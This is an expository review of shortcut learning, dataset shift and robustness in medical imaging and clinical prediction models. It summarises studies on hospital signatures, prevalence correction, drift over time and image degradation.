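When the training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did equally well on the pooled test set and at Indiana. The more the rates differed, the higher the network scored on the pooled test set. Since the researchers had changed only the rates, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that this harmed their performance at Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap.

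The risk remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

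Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, so the tube appears in many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax". A model that detects the tube could pass external validation and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 classifiers and the limits of external tests

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on a COVID-19 dataset that drew its positive and negative images from different collections. The 408 positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

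The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish data. A single research team had published both the positive and the negative images, all from the Valencia region, so there should have been fewer differences unrelated to the disease for the networks to exploit. These networks also did well on test images from the same dataset and poorly on the other dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested with only those positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which counts against the explanation that the Spanish cases were harder to see.

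To find out which features mattered, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced each prediction and then edited them. In one pair of images, they swapped the left-right markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. This raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised the log odds more. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

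Some of these shortcuts worked in both datasets. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source, and the difference in the patients' position was also present in both. Part of a model's score on external data can therefore come from shortcuts. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and shortcuts could explain some of the rest, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their conclusion is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance was due to shortcuts.

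Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove the obvious clues to where each X-ray came from. They cropped the images to the area around the lungs, which cut out most of the text and markers, and used adult patients with other kinds of pneumonia for comparison. A network trained on German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images had an AUROC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from others. A shortcut can score worse than guessing if, for example, patients without COVID-19 at a new hospital have images that look more like the German ones. When both groups of training images came from Valencia, the corresponding scores were 0.96 and 0.63, so choosing similar sources reduced the problem but did not remove it.

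Researchers can also test a dataset for particular shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If that property alone separates the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts. Three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither, although they could still contain shortcuts that the method does not test for.

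### Encoding an attribute and using it

Images also contain information about the patient that a model could use as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could recover patients' self-reported race from medical images. The finding caused concern because a network that can detect race without being given it might diagnose Black and White patients differently.

Newer models may contain this information too, although the evidence depends on the detection method. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, applied 13 detection methods to seven image models, including recent foundation models. On a public set of chest X-rays, six or seven of the methods, depending on the model, gave a positive result for race. But three of the 13 always give a positive result, even on artificial data with nothing to find, and without them the count was three or four out of ten.

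A network encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the network's internal values. It uses the attribute if changing that encoded information would change the diagnosis. A network can encode age by accident, for instance because it locates the lungs by the shape of the ribs, which varies with age, and still make the same diagnosis whatever the patient's age. Using age is not always a fault, since many diseases are more common in older people.

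Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a method called ShorT to tell the two apart. They count an attribute as a shortcut if the network's use of it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to diagnose a condition. Then freeze it and train a small add-on to predict age from its last internal layer. The smaller the add-on's error, the more strongly the network encodes age.
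2. Retrain the network with the age predictor attached, so that each training step follows (gradient of the diagnosis loss) + λ × (gradient of the age loss). A positive λ makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative λ makes it encode age less.
3. Repeat for 25 values of λ, with five random starting points each, which gives 125 networks.
4. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair. Brown and colleagues measured fairness by how steeply sensitivity and the false positive rate change with age.

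The table shows results for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays and acne on skin photographs. A negative correlation means that models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair.

| Condition and training data | Difference in mean age, patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
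| Effusion, age gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

How well a network encoded age was by itself a poor guide to its fairness. Among networks for detecting effusion that could all predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data were balanced and by about 47% per decade when the data had a wider age gap.

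Brown and colleagues also tested networks that diagnose an enlarged heart and found that those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47, positive here because they measured encoding by accuracy instead of error). Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut had not improved the original's accuracy.

The result for acne is less certain. The networks missed more acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues did not find that a shortcut was the cause. The correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, but only the effusion correlation had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. ShorT tests only whether a shortcut is statistically detectable, not how large it is. It also requires patients' demographic data and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably.

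### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Zech and colleagues trained their networks on two hospitals' images for one main task. Foundation models learn from far more varied data, so any one hospital's signature might matter less. Pathology is a good test of this because each laboratory's methods of slicing, staining and scanning tissue leave a recognisable trace in the images.

Developers train pathology foundation models on millions of small image patches, mostly without labels. The model turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar patches. Someone else can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings to recognise a cancer. Because the foundation model is rewarded for capturing any recurring pattern, including stain colour, its embeddings can contain a hospital signature before anyone has chosen a disease to predict. Every classifier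 built on those embeddings could then use the signature as a shortcut.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index to measure this. For each patch, they found the k patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and then calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre),

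with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre on which patches end up close together.

They tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres, with k = 50. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A simple classifier could predict the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

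De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. If the embeddings contained no information about the medical centre, 20% of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches, even though it can in principle learn to ignore the parts of the embedding that identify the hospital. They also doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's signature cleanly afterwards, because centres treat different patients, so information about the hospital overlaps with information about the disease.

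Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case in which a model classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples.

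*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would be full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692, but Phikon-v2's score in the earlier study shows that a larger successor can do worse. Kömen and colleagues also adjusted the images' colours to a common standard and corrected the embeddings for differences between centres, but even together these methods did not eliminate the drop in performance from one centre to another. A newer fine-tuning method, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, but a better index does not guarantee better diagnoses at a new hospital.

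### One name for two scales

PathoROB's scores cannot be compared with those of de Jong and colleagues, because the two versions of the Robustness Index use different formulas. PathoROB ignores neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre, or neither, since they do not show which of the two matters more. It calculates

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS the number with other biology from the same centre. This version runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences balance at 0.5. The original ratio has no upper limit, and they balance at 1.

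Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours: 25 share its cancer type and centre, 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre, and 5 share neither. The original index is (25 + 5) / (25 + 15) = 0.75, while PathoROB's is 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. There is no fixed conversion between the two. If the four counts were 20, 10, 20 and 0, the original index would still be 0.75, but PathoROB's would be 0.33.

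The number of neighbours also varies. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the ratio with 25 neighbours instead of 50. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with others calculated the same way on the same data.

### Patches that an average hides

Both versions also reduce a model to a single number. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches labelled as tumour or normal, PathoROB's index used only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model. The index examines a fixed number of neighbours for each patch, and the other patches had no informative ones among them, so different models were scored on different patches.

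Grisi and colleagues gave every patch its own score by searching outward until they had found five neighbours of each informative type:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other centres, and d_OS the average distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre. A negative margin means that the patch lies closer to the wrong tissue from its own hospital than to the right tissue from elsewhere. The table gives results on Camelyon for five of the 20 pathology models, and for DINOv2-B, a model of ordinary photographs that Grisi and colleagues included for comparison.

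| Model | PathoROB's index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less | Average margin of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| UNI | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |

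Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches on the wrong side of zero. The photograph model had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the least accurate at telling tumour from normal tissue.

On two other datasets, the typical patch had a positive margin for nearly every model. But the worst 10% of patches had a negative average margin for all 20 models on all three datasets. If those patches came mostly from one hospital or one rare kind of tumour, a good overall average could hide a model's failure on that subgroup.

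A negative margin describes how the embeddings encode the centre, but not whether a classifier uses that information. To test this, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre predicted the diagnosis increasingly strongly, much as Zech and colleagues had done with pneumonia. Classifiers built on models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at centres that had supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. PathoROB's index predicted the losses at the training centres about equally well, so the margin's main benefit is that it identifies individual patches at risk.

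Both measures require researchers to know which shortcut they are looking for and to label every image for it. Grisi and colleagues labelled images by medical centre, which combines the effects of the scanner, the stain and the way staff prepared the tissue. If a laboratory changed its stain partway through data collection without recording it, neither measure could separate the effect of that change from the biology.

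## Shift between hospitals and over time

A model that has learned no shortcut can still fail at a new hospital, because the patients, equipment or treatments there differ from those in its training data. These can also change over time at a hospital that already uses the model, a form of distribution shift called drift. Whether staff can detect or correct a shift depends on which part of the data has changed.

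### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for a patient's inputs and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for disease and Y = 0 for none. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and label. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

P(X) is how often each kind of patient or image occurs. P(Y | X) is the risk of disease given the inputs, which a prediction model is trained to estimate. P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with and without it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three types of shift by which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

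| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A new scanner takes sharper images |
| Label shift, or prior shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An epidemic makes the disease more common |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | A new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same test results |

Under covariate shift, a model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would still give every patient the right risk. Real models learn it only approximately and tend to do worst on inputs that were rare in training, so a new scanner can do harm by producing many such images. The new scanner causes pure covariate shift only if the same image indicates the same risk on either machine. If healthy lungs look hazier on the new machine, a hazy image is weaker evidence of pneumonia than before, and P(Y | X) has changed as well.

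Label shift also changes P(Y | X). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes stronger evidence during an epidemic, even if pneumonia still causes the same symptoms. Label shift is the easiest of the three to correct because, by definition, P(X | Y) stays fixed.

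Definitions of concept shift vary. The paper *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for studying shift, requires P(X) to stay fixed, as in the table. Other researchers call any change in P(Y | X) concept shift, and by that definition the cough would count too.

### The same test at two prevalences

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai showed the disease, compared with about 1% at the other two hospital systems. Suppose 1,000 patients at each prevalence take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

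| | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 342 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 308 | 9 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 658 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 66 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 308 / 374 = 82% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The test makes errors at the same rates in both places. But where pneumonia is rare, 11 of every 12 alarms are false, and doctors may well start to ignore them.

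The effect of prevalence is easier to handle with odds, p / (1 − p), than with probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given x = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × odds of disease before seeing x.

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly x points to disease. For a positive result from this test, it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At a prevalence of 34.2%, a positive result raises the odds of disease from 0.52 to 4.68, which is a probability of 82%. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises the odds from 0.0101 to 0.091, which is a probability of 8%.

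Under label shift, the likelihood ratio is the same in both places, so only the last factor needs replacing. If π_old is the prevalence in the training data and π_new the prevalence at the new hospital, then

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Moving from 34.2% to 1% multiplies all odds by about 0.019. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 1.9%, and a predicted risk of 90% becomes 15%.

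Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old).

*A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) applies this formula to a model that predicts outcomes around surgery. The correction adds the same constant to every patient's log odds, so it changes the calibration intercept but not the AUROC.

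The corrected risks are right only if the model was originally well calibrated and patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, as do patients without it. Zech and colleagues' hospitals probably don't meet the second condition. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were severely ill, and pneumonia in healthier patients may be fainter on an X-ray. The model's sensitivity would then be lower at the new hospital, and rescaling the odds would not restore it.

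### What unlabelled data can reveal

The correction also needs the new prevalence, which a hospital may not know until doctors have confirmed the diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from the model's predictions alone, if the change is a label shift. The share of patients that a test flags is

q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

which rearranges to

π = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

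If the test described above flags 18% of patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 10%. If it flags 26% the next month, the estimate doubles to 20%. The model does not have to be accurate for this to work, as long as it flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. (Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.)

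But the rise to 26% could have other causes. For example, a new scanner could have lowered the specificity from 90% to about 81% while the prevalence stayed at 10%. A hospital that assumed label shift would then conclude that 69% of flagged patients had the disease, when the true figure was about 35%. Both explanations produce the same share of flagged patients, so to tell which is right, the hospital has to check diagnoses, or at least find out whether the radiology department has a new scanner.

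Pure concept shift cannot be detected from unlabelled data, because these data are a sample from P(X), and the same P(X) is compatible with any P(Y | X). Suppose a new drug halves the death rate in a group of patients whose ages, symptoms and blood tests look just like last year's. The model receives the same inputs and gives the same predicted risks of death, which are now twice as high as they should be. Software that compares this year's inputs or predictions with last year's will find no difference. The error can be detected only from the patients' outcomes.

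### What changes in hospitals

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, groups the causes of shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The examples below come from the letter's supplement.

| Category | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
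| Technology | Intensive care data moved from one record system to another | A model that predicted deaths suddenly got worse, because the new system recorded identical measurements differently |
| Technology | US hospitals moved from the ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10 | In insurance claims from over 18 million adults, one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency at once by more than 20% |
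| Population and setting | Researchers took a rheumatoid arthritis model from a university hospital to a public safety-net hospital | The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 |
| Population and setting | More patients took statins | A cardiovascular risk model became miscalibrated |
| Behaviour | US public insurers introduced new codes and payment groups for sepsis | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, practically overnight |
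| Behaviour | Doctors marked suspicious moles with a surgical pen | A melanoma classifier's specificity differed by up to 40% |

Few of these shifts fit a single formal type. The jump in recorded sepsis prevalence looks like label shift, but recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell at the same time, as expected if hospitals had begun to record milder cases. If so, P(X | Y) changed too, and rescaling the odds would raise every patient's predicted risk even though sepsis had not become more common.

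The COVID-19 pandemic caused a shift at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a widely sold sepsis alert model made by Epic Systems. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. According to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, daily alerts had risen by 43% while true cases declined.

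In a hypothetical group of 1,000 inpatients, 50 have bacterial sepsis, and 40 of those have a fever. Of the other 950, 95 have a fever. The risk of sepsis given a fever is therefore 40 / 135, or about 30%. If a new virus raises the number of feverish patients without sepsis from 95 to 380, that risk drops to 40 / 420, or just under 10%. More patients now have a fever, so P(X) has changed, and a smaller share of them have sepsis, so P(Y | X) has changed. If sepsis also becomes rarer, P(Y) changes too. A model that still treats fever as it did before the virus will send more alerts, and a larger share of them will be wrong.

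Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, and hospitals to set up a committee that hears about new equipment, software and codes before they arrive. This makes sense given how little unlabelled data can reveal. A committee that knows about the new scanner does not have to infer it from the predictions. (Their list also includes changes in behaviour that the AI system itself brings about.)

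### A pulmonary embolism model in Dresden

The drop in performance at a new hospital varies widely between models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* summarises a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, which found that 81% did worse on external data and nearly 25% lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. The 81% appears to include any decrease, however small, and about half of models whose true performance was unchanged would score lower on external data by chance. The losses of 0.1 or more are harder to attribute to chance.

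Some models still perform well on data from a new hospital. In *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection challenge*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested the model that came second in a 2020 Radiological Society of North America competition to find pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs) on CT scans. The competition's organisers supplied 9,446 scans. Hahlbohm and colleagues used scans of 1,038 patients from their own department in Dresden, taken between 2015 and 2022.

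The AUROC was 0.94, higher than the 0.89 that the model's developer had reported, but this does not show that the model had become better at finding clots. The researchers left out scans with ambiguous written reports, which may have made the Dresden set easier, and their images had thinner slices. A radiologist who rechecked the 17 apparent false alarms also found that five were clots the original labelling had missed.

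The overall result also hides a large difference between kinds of clot.

| Location of the clot | Patients | Missed by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central arteries | 136 | 0 | 100% |
| Lobar or segmental arteries | 303 | 55 | 82% |
| Only the small subsegmental arteries | 72 | 45 | 38% |
| All | 511 | 100 | 80% |

The competition had not covered clots confined to the subsegmental arteries, so the model's developer had not trained it specifically to find them. The sensitivity of 80% therefore depends on the mix of clot locations among Dresden's patients. At a hospital where 20% of clots were central, 30% lobar or segmental and 50% subsegmental, the same model would find only about 63% of them, even if embolism were as common as in Dresden. The different mix changes P(X | Y), which the odds correction cannot fix.

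Hahlbohm and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.48 for subsegmental clots, but the 45 missed clots out of 72 are better evidence of the model's weakness. They used the model's probability of any embolism to distinguish these patients, apparently from everyone else in the dataset, including patients with larger clots. A model that works properly will give many patients with larger clots a higher probability, which lowers this AUROC and makes the model look worse than it is.

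Nearly half of the Dresden patients had an embolism, because the researchers combined all the positive cases with a random selection of the negative ones. Of the 428 patients the model flagged, 411 had a recorded clot, a positive predictive value of 96%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that predictive values from test sets enriched with positive cases may not apply to routine practice, and the Dresden data support this. When Hahlbohm and colleagues randomly removed positive cases until only 5% of patients had an embolism, the sensitivity was 84% and the specificity 95%, which implies a positive predictive value of about 47%. The AUROC hardly changed, as expected, because removing cases at random creates pure label shift. In a real hospital where embolisms are rarer, the kinds of embolism might also differ.

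### Twelve years of hospital records in Boston

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI Performance Variations*, studied change over time at a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their data, from the public MIMIC-IV dataset, covered 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. For each of the 12 years, they trained models to predict death in hospital from the patient's characteristics and the diagnosis and procedure codes. They then tested every model on every year. (Hospitals usually assign these codes after discharge, so such models are useful for studying shift but not for warning a doctor.)

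Models generally did best when their training and test years were both before or both after the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The researchers had already merged the two coding systems into common chapters, such as "diseases of the circulatory system", but this did not remove the effect of the change. The proportion of patients who died stayed stable, so there was no label shift. However, many chapters changed in frequency (covariate shift), and some changed in how strongly they predicted death (concept shift). Both shifts could occur without any change in the patients' illnesses.

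Fernández-Narro and colleagues also compared the distributions of the inputs from year to year, without using any model. The years fell into two groups, before and after the new codes, which largely matched the two groups in model performance. The researchers propose using such comparisons as an early warning.

However, the evidence for this comes from one large event at one hospital. Neighbouring years tend to resemble each other whatever the cause, so a significance test that treats the 12 years as independent will overstate the match. MIMIC-IV also disguises admission dates, so the assigned year may be one year early or late. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper than it was, although their main conclusions held when they used three-year periods instead. Even if the method works for changes in coding, it would miss a new treatment that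 did not change the inputs.

### Six years in an Australian emergency department

A hospital can also have drift that the AUROC does not detect. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction from emergency triage*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed from what a nurse records on arrival. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth in 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use, quarter by quarter, on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They also ran two versions that they retrained on all the data up to that point, one every three months and the other every six.

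| | 2016–2017, training | 2018–2023, never retrained | 2018–2023, retrained every six months | 2018–2023, retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

The researchers forecast the number of beds needed by adding up all the patients' predicted probabilities of admission. The bed error is the gap between this forecast and the number of patients admitted. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies among patients with similar predictions.

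The original model's AUROC was slightly higher than in training, but AUROC does not change when every predicted probability is too high by the same amount. At this hospital, which had about 208 emergency visits a day, an excess of 3.6 percentage points would make the forecast too high by about seven beds, or 12% of the roughly 62 daily admissions.

Changing prevalence could account for part of the error. The hospital admitted 30.7% of emergency patients in the training years but only 28.1% in 2022, so a model that kept predicting the old rate would have overestimated admissions by about five a day. Other things changed too, especially the mix of patients' complaints. The model did worst in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

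The 0.04 in the table exaggerates the decline, because fitting a model to a set of patients tends to make its predictions add up to that set's total. A fairer starting point is the best quarter after training, when the error was 0.47 beds, compared with 13.1 beds in the worst quarter.

Retraining every six months cut the average error by nearly half, and retraining every three months brought no further benefit. The bed error of the retrained models still grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used all the earlier data, so a large recent change could carry little weight. These results come from one hospital during a pandemic, and the effects may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

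Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). Over nine years, the models' discrimination stayed stable but their calibration got worse. Both the rate of kidney injury and its links to the models' inputs had changed.

### Do all models decay?

People often quote a figure of 91% as the share of machine-learning models that get worse with age. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who tried four standard types of model on 32 datasets, which gives 128 pairs. For each pair, they repeatedly trained a model on one year of data and tested it after various delays. They measured ageing with

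relative error = (mean squared error after the delay) / (mean squared error at training time),

so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

Only four of the 32 datasets came from health care, and these recorded how long outpatients waited for an examination. The others covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. No model diagnosed a disease or predicted a patient's outcome. The four hospital datasets account for 16 of the 128 model-dataset pairs, and the 91% of pairs that degraded could include as few as four of those 16 or all of them.

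Vela and colleagues also give no threshold for how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded, so the 91% may mix trivial losses with serious ones. Some of their models, including one for patient waiting times, kept almost the same error for several years. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then failed, while a linear model remained accurate. The study does not establish how often medical AI degrades, but it is good evidence that models can age without any abrupt change in the data, and that ageing depends on the type of model as well as on the data.

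In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes such as new diagnoses and abnormal blood tests. They counted each outcome in each year as a separate task, which gave 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020.

For each task, Ji and colleagues trained one model on the current year's data and another on the previous year's, and tested both on the current year. They counted a shift only if the newer model did significantly better. This comparison distinguishes an outdated model from a task that has become harder, which would lower both models' scores. The relative error that Vela and colleagues used cannot distinguish these two cases.

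By this test, 9.7% of the tasks had shifted for the population as a whole, but 93.0% had shifted for some subgroup. An algorithm found these subgroups by searching for patients on whom the older model did worse, then confirmed the difference on patients it had not seen. It could also use the outcome to define a subgroup, such as "aged 45 to 50 and diagnosed with cancer", which a doctor cannot identify before the diagnosis. So the result suggests that older models often do worse for some patients even when the average is stable, but it does not show that 93% of models have become unsafe. But the comparison covers a gap of only one year, and a model used for five years may do worse still.

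Guan and colleagues describe a study that tracked four models for predicting deaths after emergency admission, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, was a poor predictor of how long they would last.

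## Corrupted inputs and deliberate attacks

A model can fail because a single input is damaged, as well as when a new scanner or a new set of diagnosis codes changes the data for many patients at once. The patient may have moved during the scan, software may have compressed the file too heavily, or a nurse may have typed a temperature of 39.8°C as 93.8. Poor staining can also spoil a tissue sample, and sensor noise can spoil any image.

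These are accidents, and they would happen whichever model the hospital used. An adversary chooses a change because of its effect on the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a finished model give the wrong answer. Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from. (Honest label errors can also damage a training set, but nobody has picked them for their effect.)

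### Average case and worst case

Let x be an image with the correct label y, f the model, L the loss and δ a change to the image. Average-case robustness concerns the expected loss over the changes that occur by chance:

E[L(f(x + δ), y)], with δ random.

Worst-case robustness concerns the largest loss over all images within a small distance γ of the original:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

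Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any single pixel.

Random noise and deliberate attacks can have very different effects, even when they change each pixel by the same amount. Suppose a simple model adds up evidence from 10,000 pixels, and changing one pixel's brightness by 1% moves the log odds of cancer by 0.001, up or down. If every pixel changes in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the log odds typically move by about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, enough to turn a predicted risk of 1% into 1.1%. If every change raises the log odds, they rise by 10, and the predicted risk becomes 99.6%. A doctor would probably see no difference between the two images. Random noise would almost never produce the second one, so a model can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail badly in the worst case.

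Good worst-case performance does not guarantee good average performance either. Heavy blur can change many pixels by far more than γ, so the worst-case formula does not cover the blurred image. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that inputs found by searching within such a limit may not resemble anything a model would receive in practice.

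### Damaged X-rays of the wrist

In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. They made dozens of altered versions of their full test set of 640 X-rays, 295 of which showed a fracture. The error counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Test images | Accuracy | Fractures missed, of 295 | False alarms, of 345 |
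|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Screenshots from one image viewer | 78.1% | 35 | 105 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

Compression and contrast enhancement reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but with very different consequences for patients. Compression caused 99 extra false alarms and no extra missed fractures, while contrast enhancement made the network miss nearly half of all fractures. Software applies contrast enhancement to help human readers, so it isn't damage in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues advise using it only with networks trained on such images.

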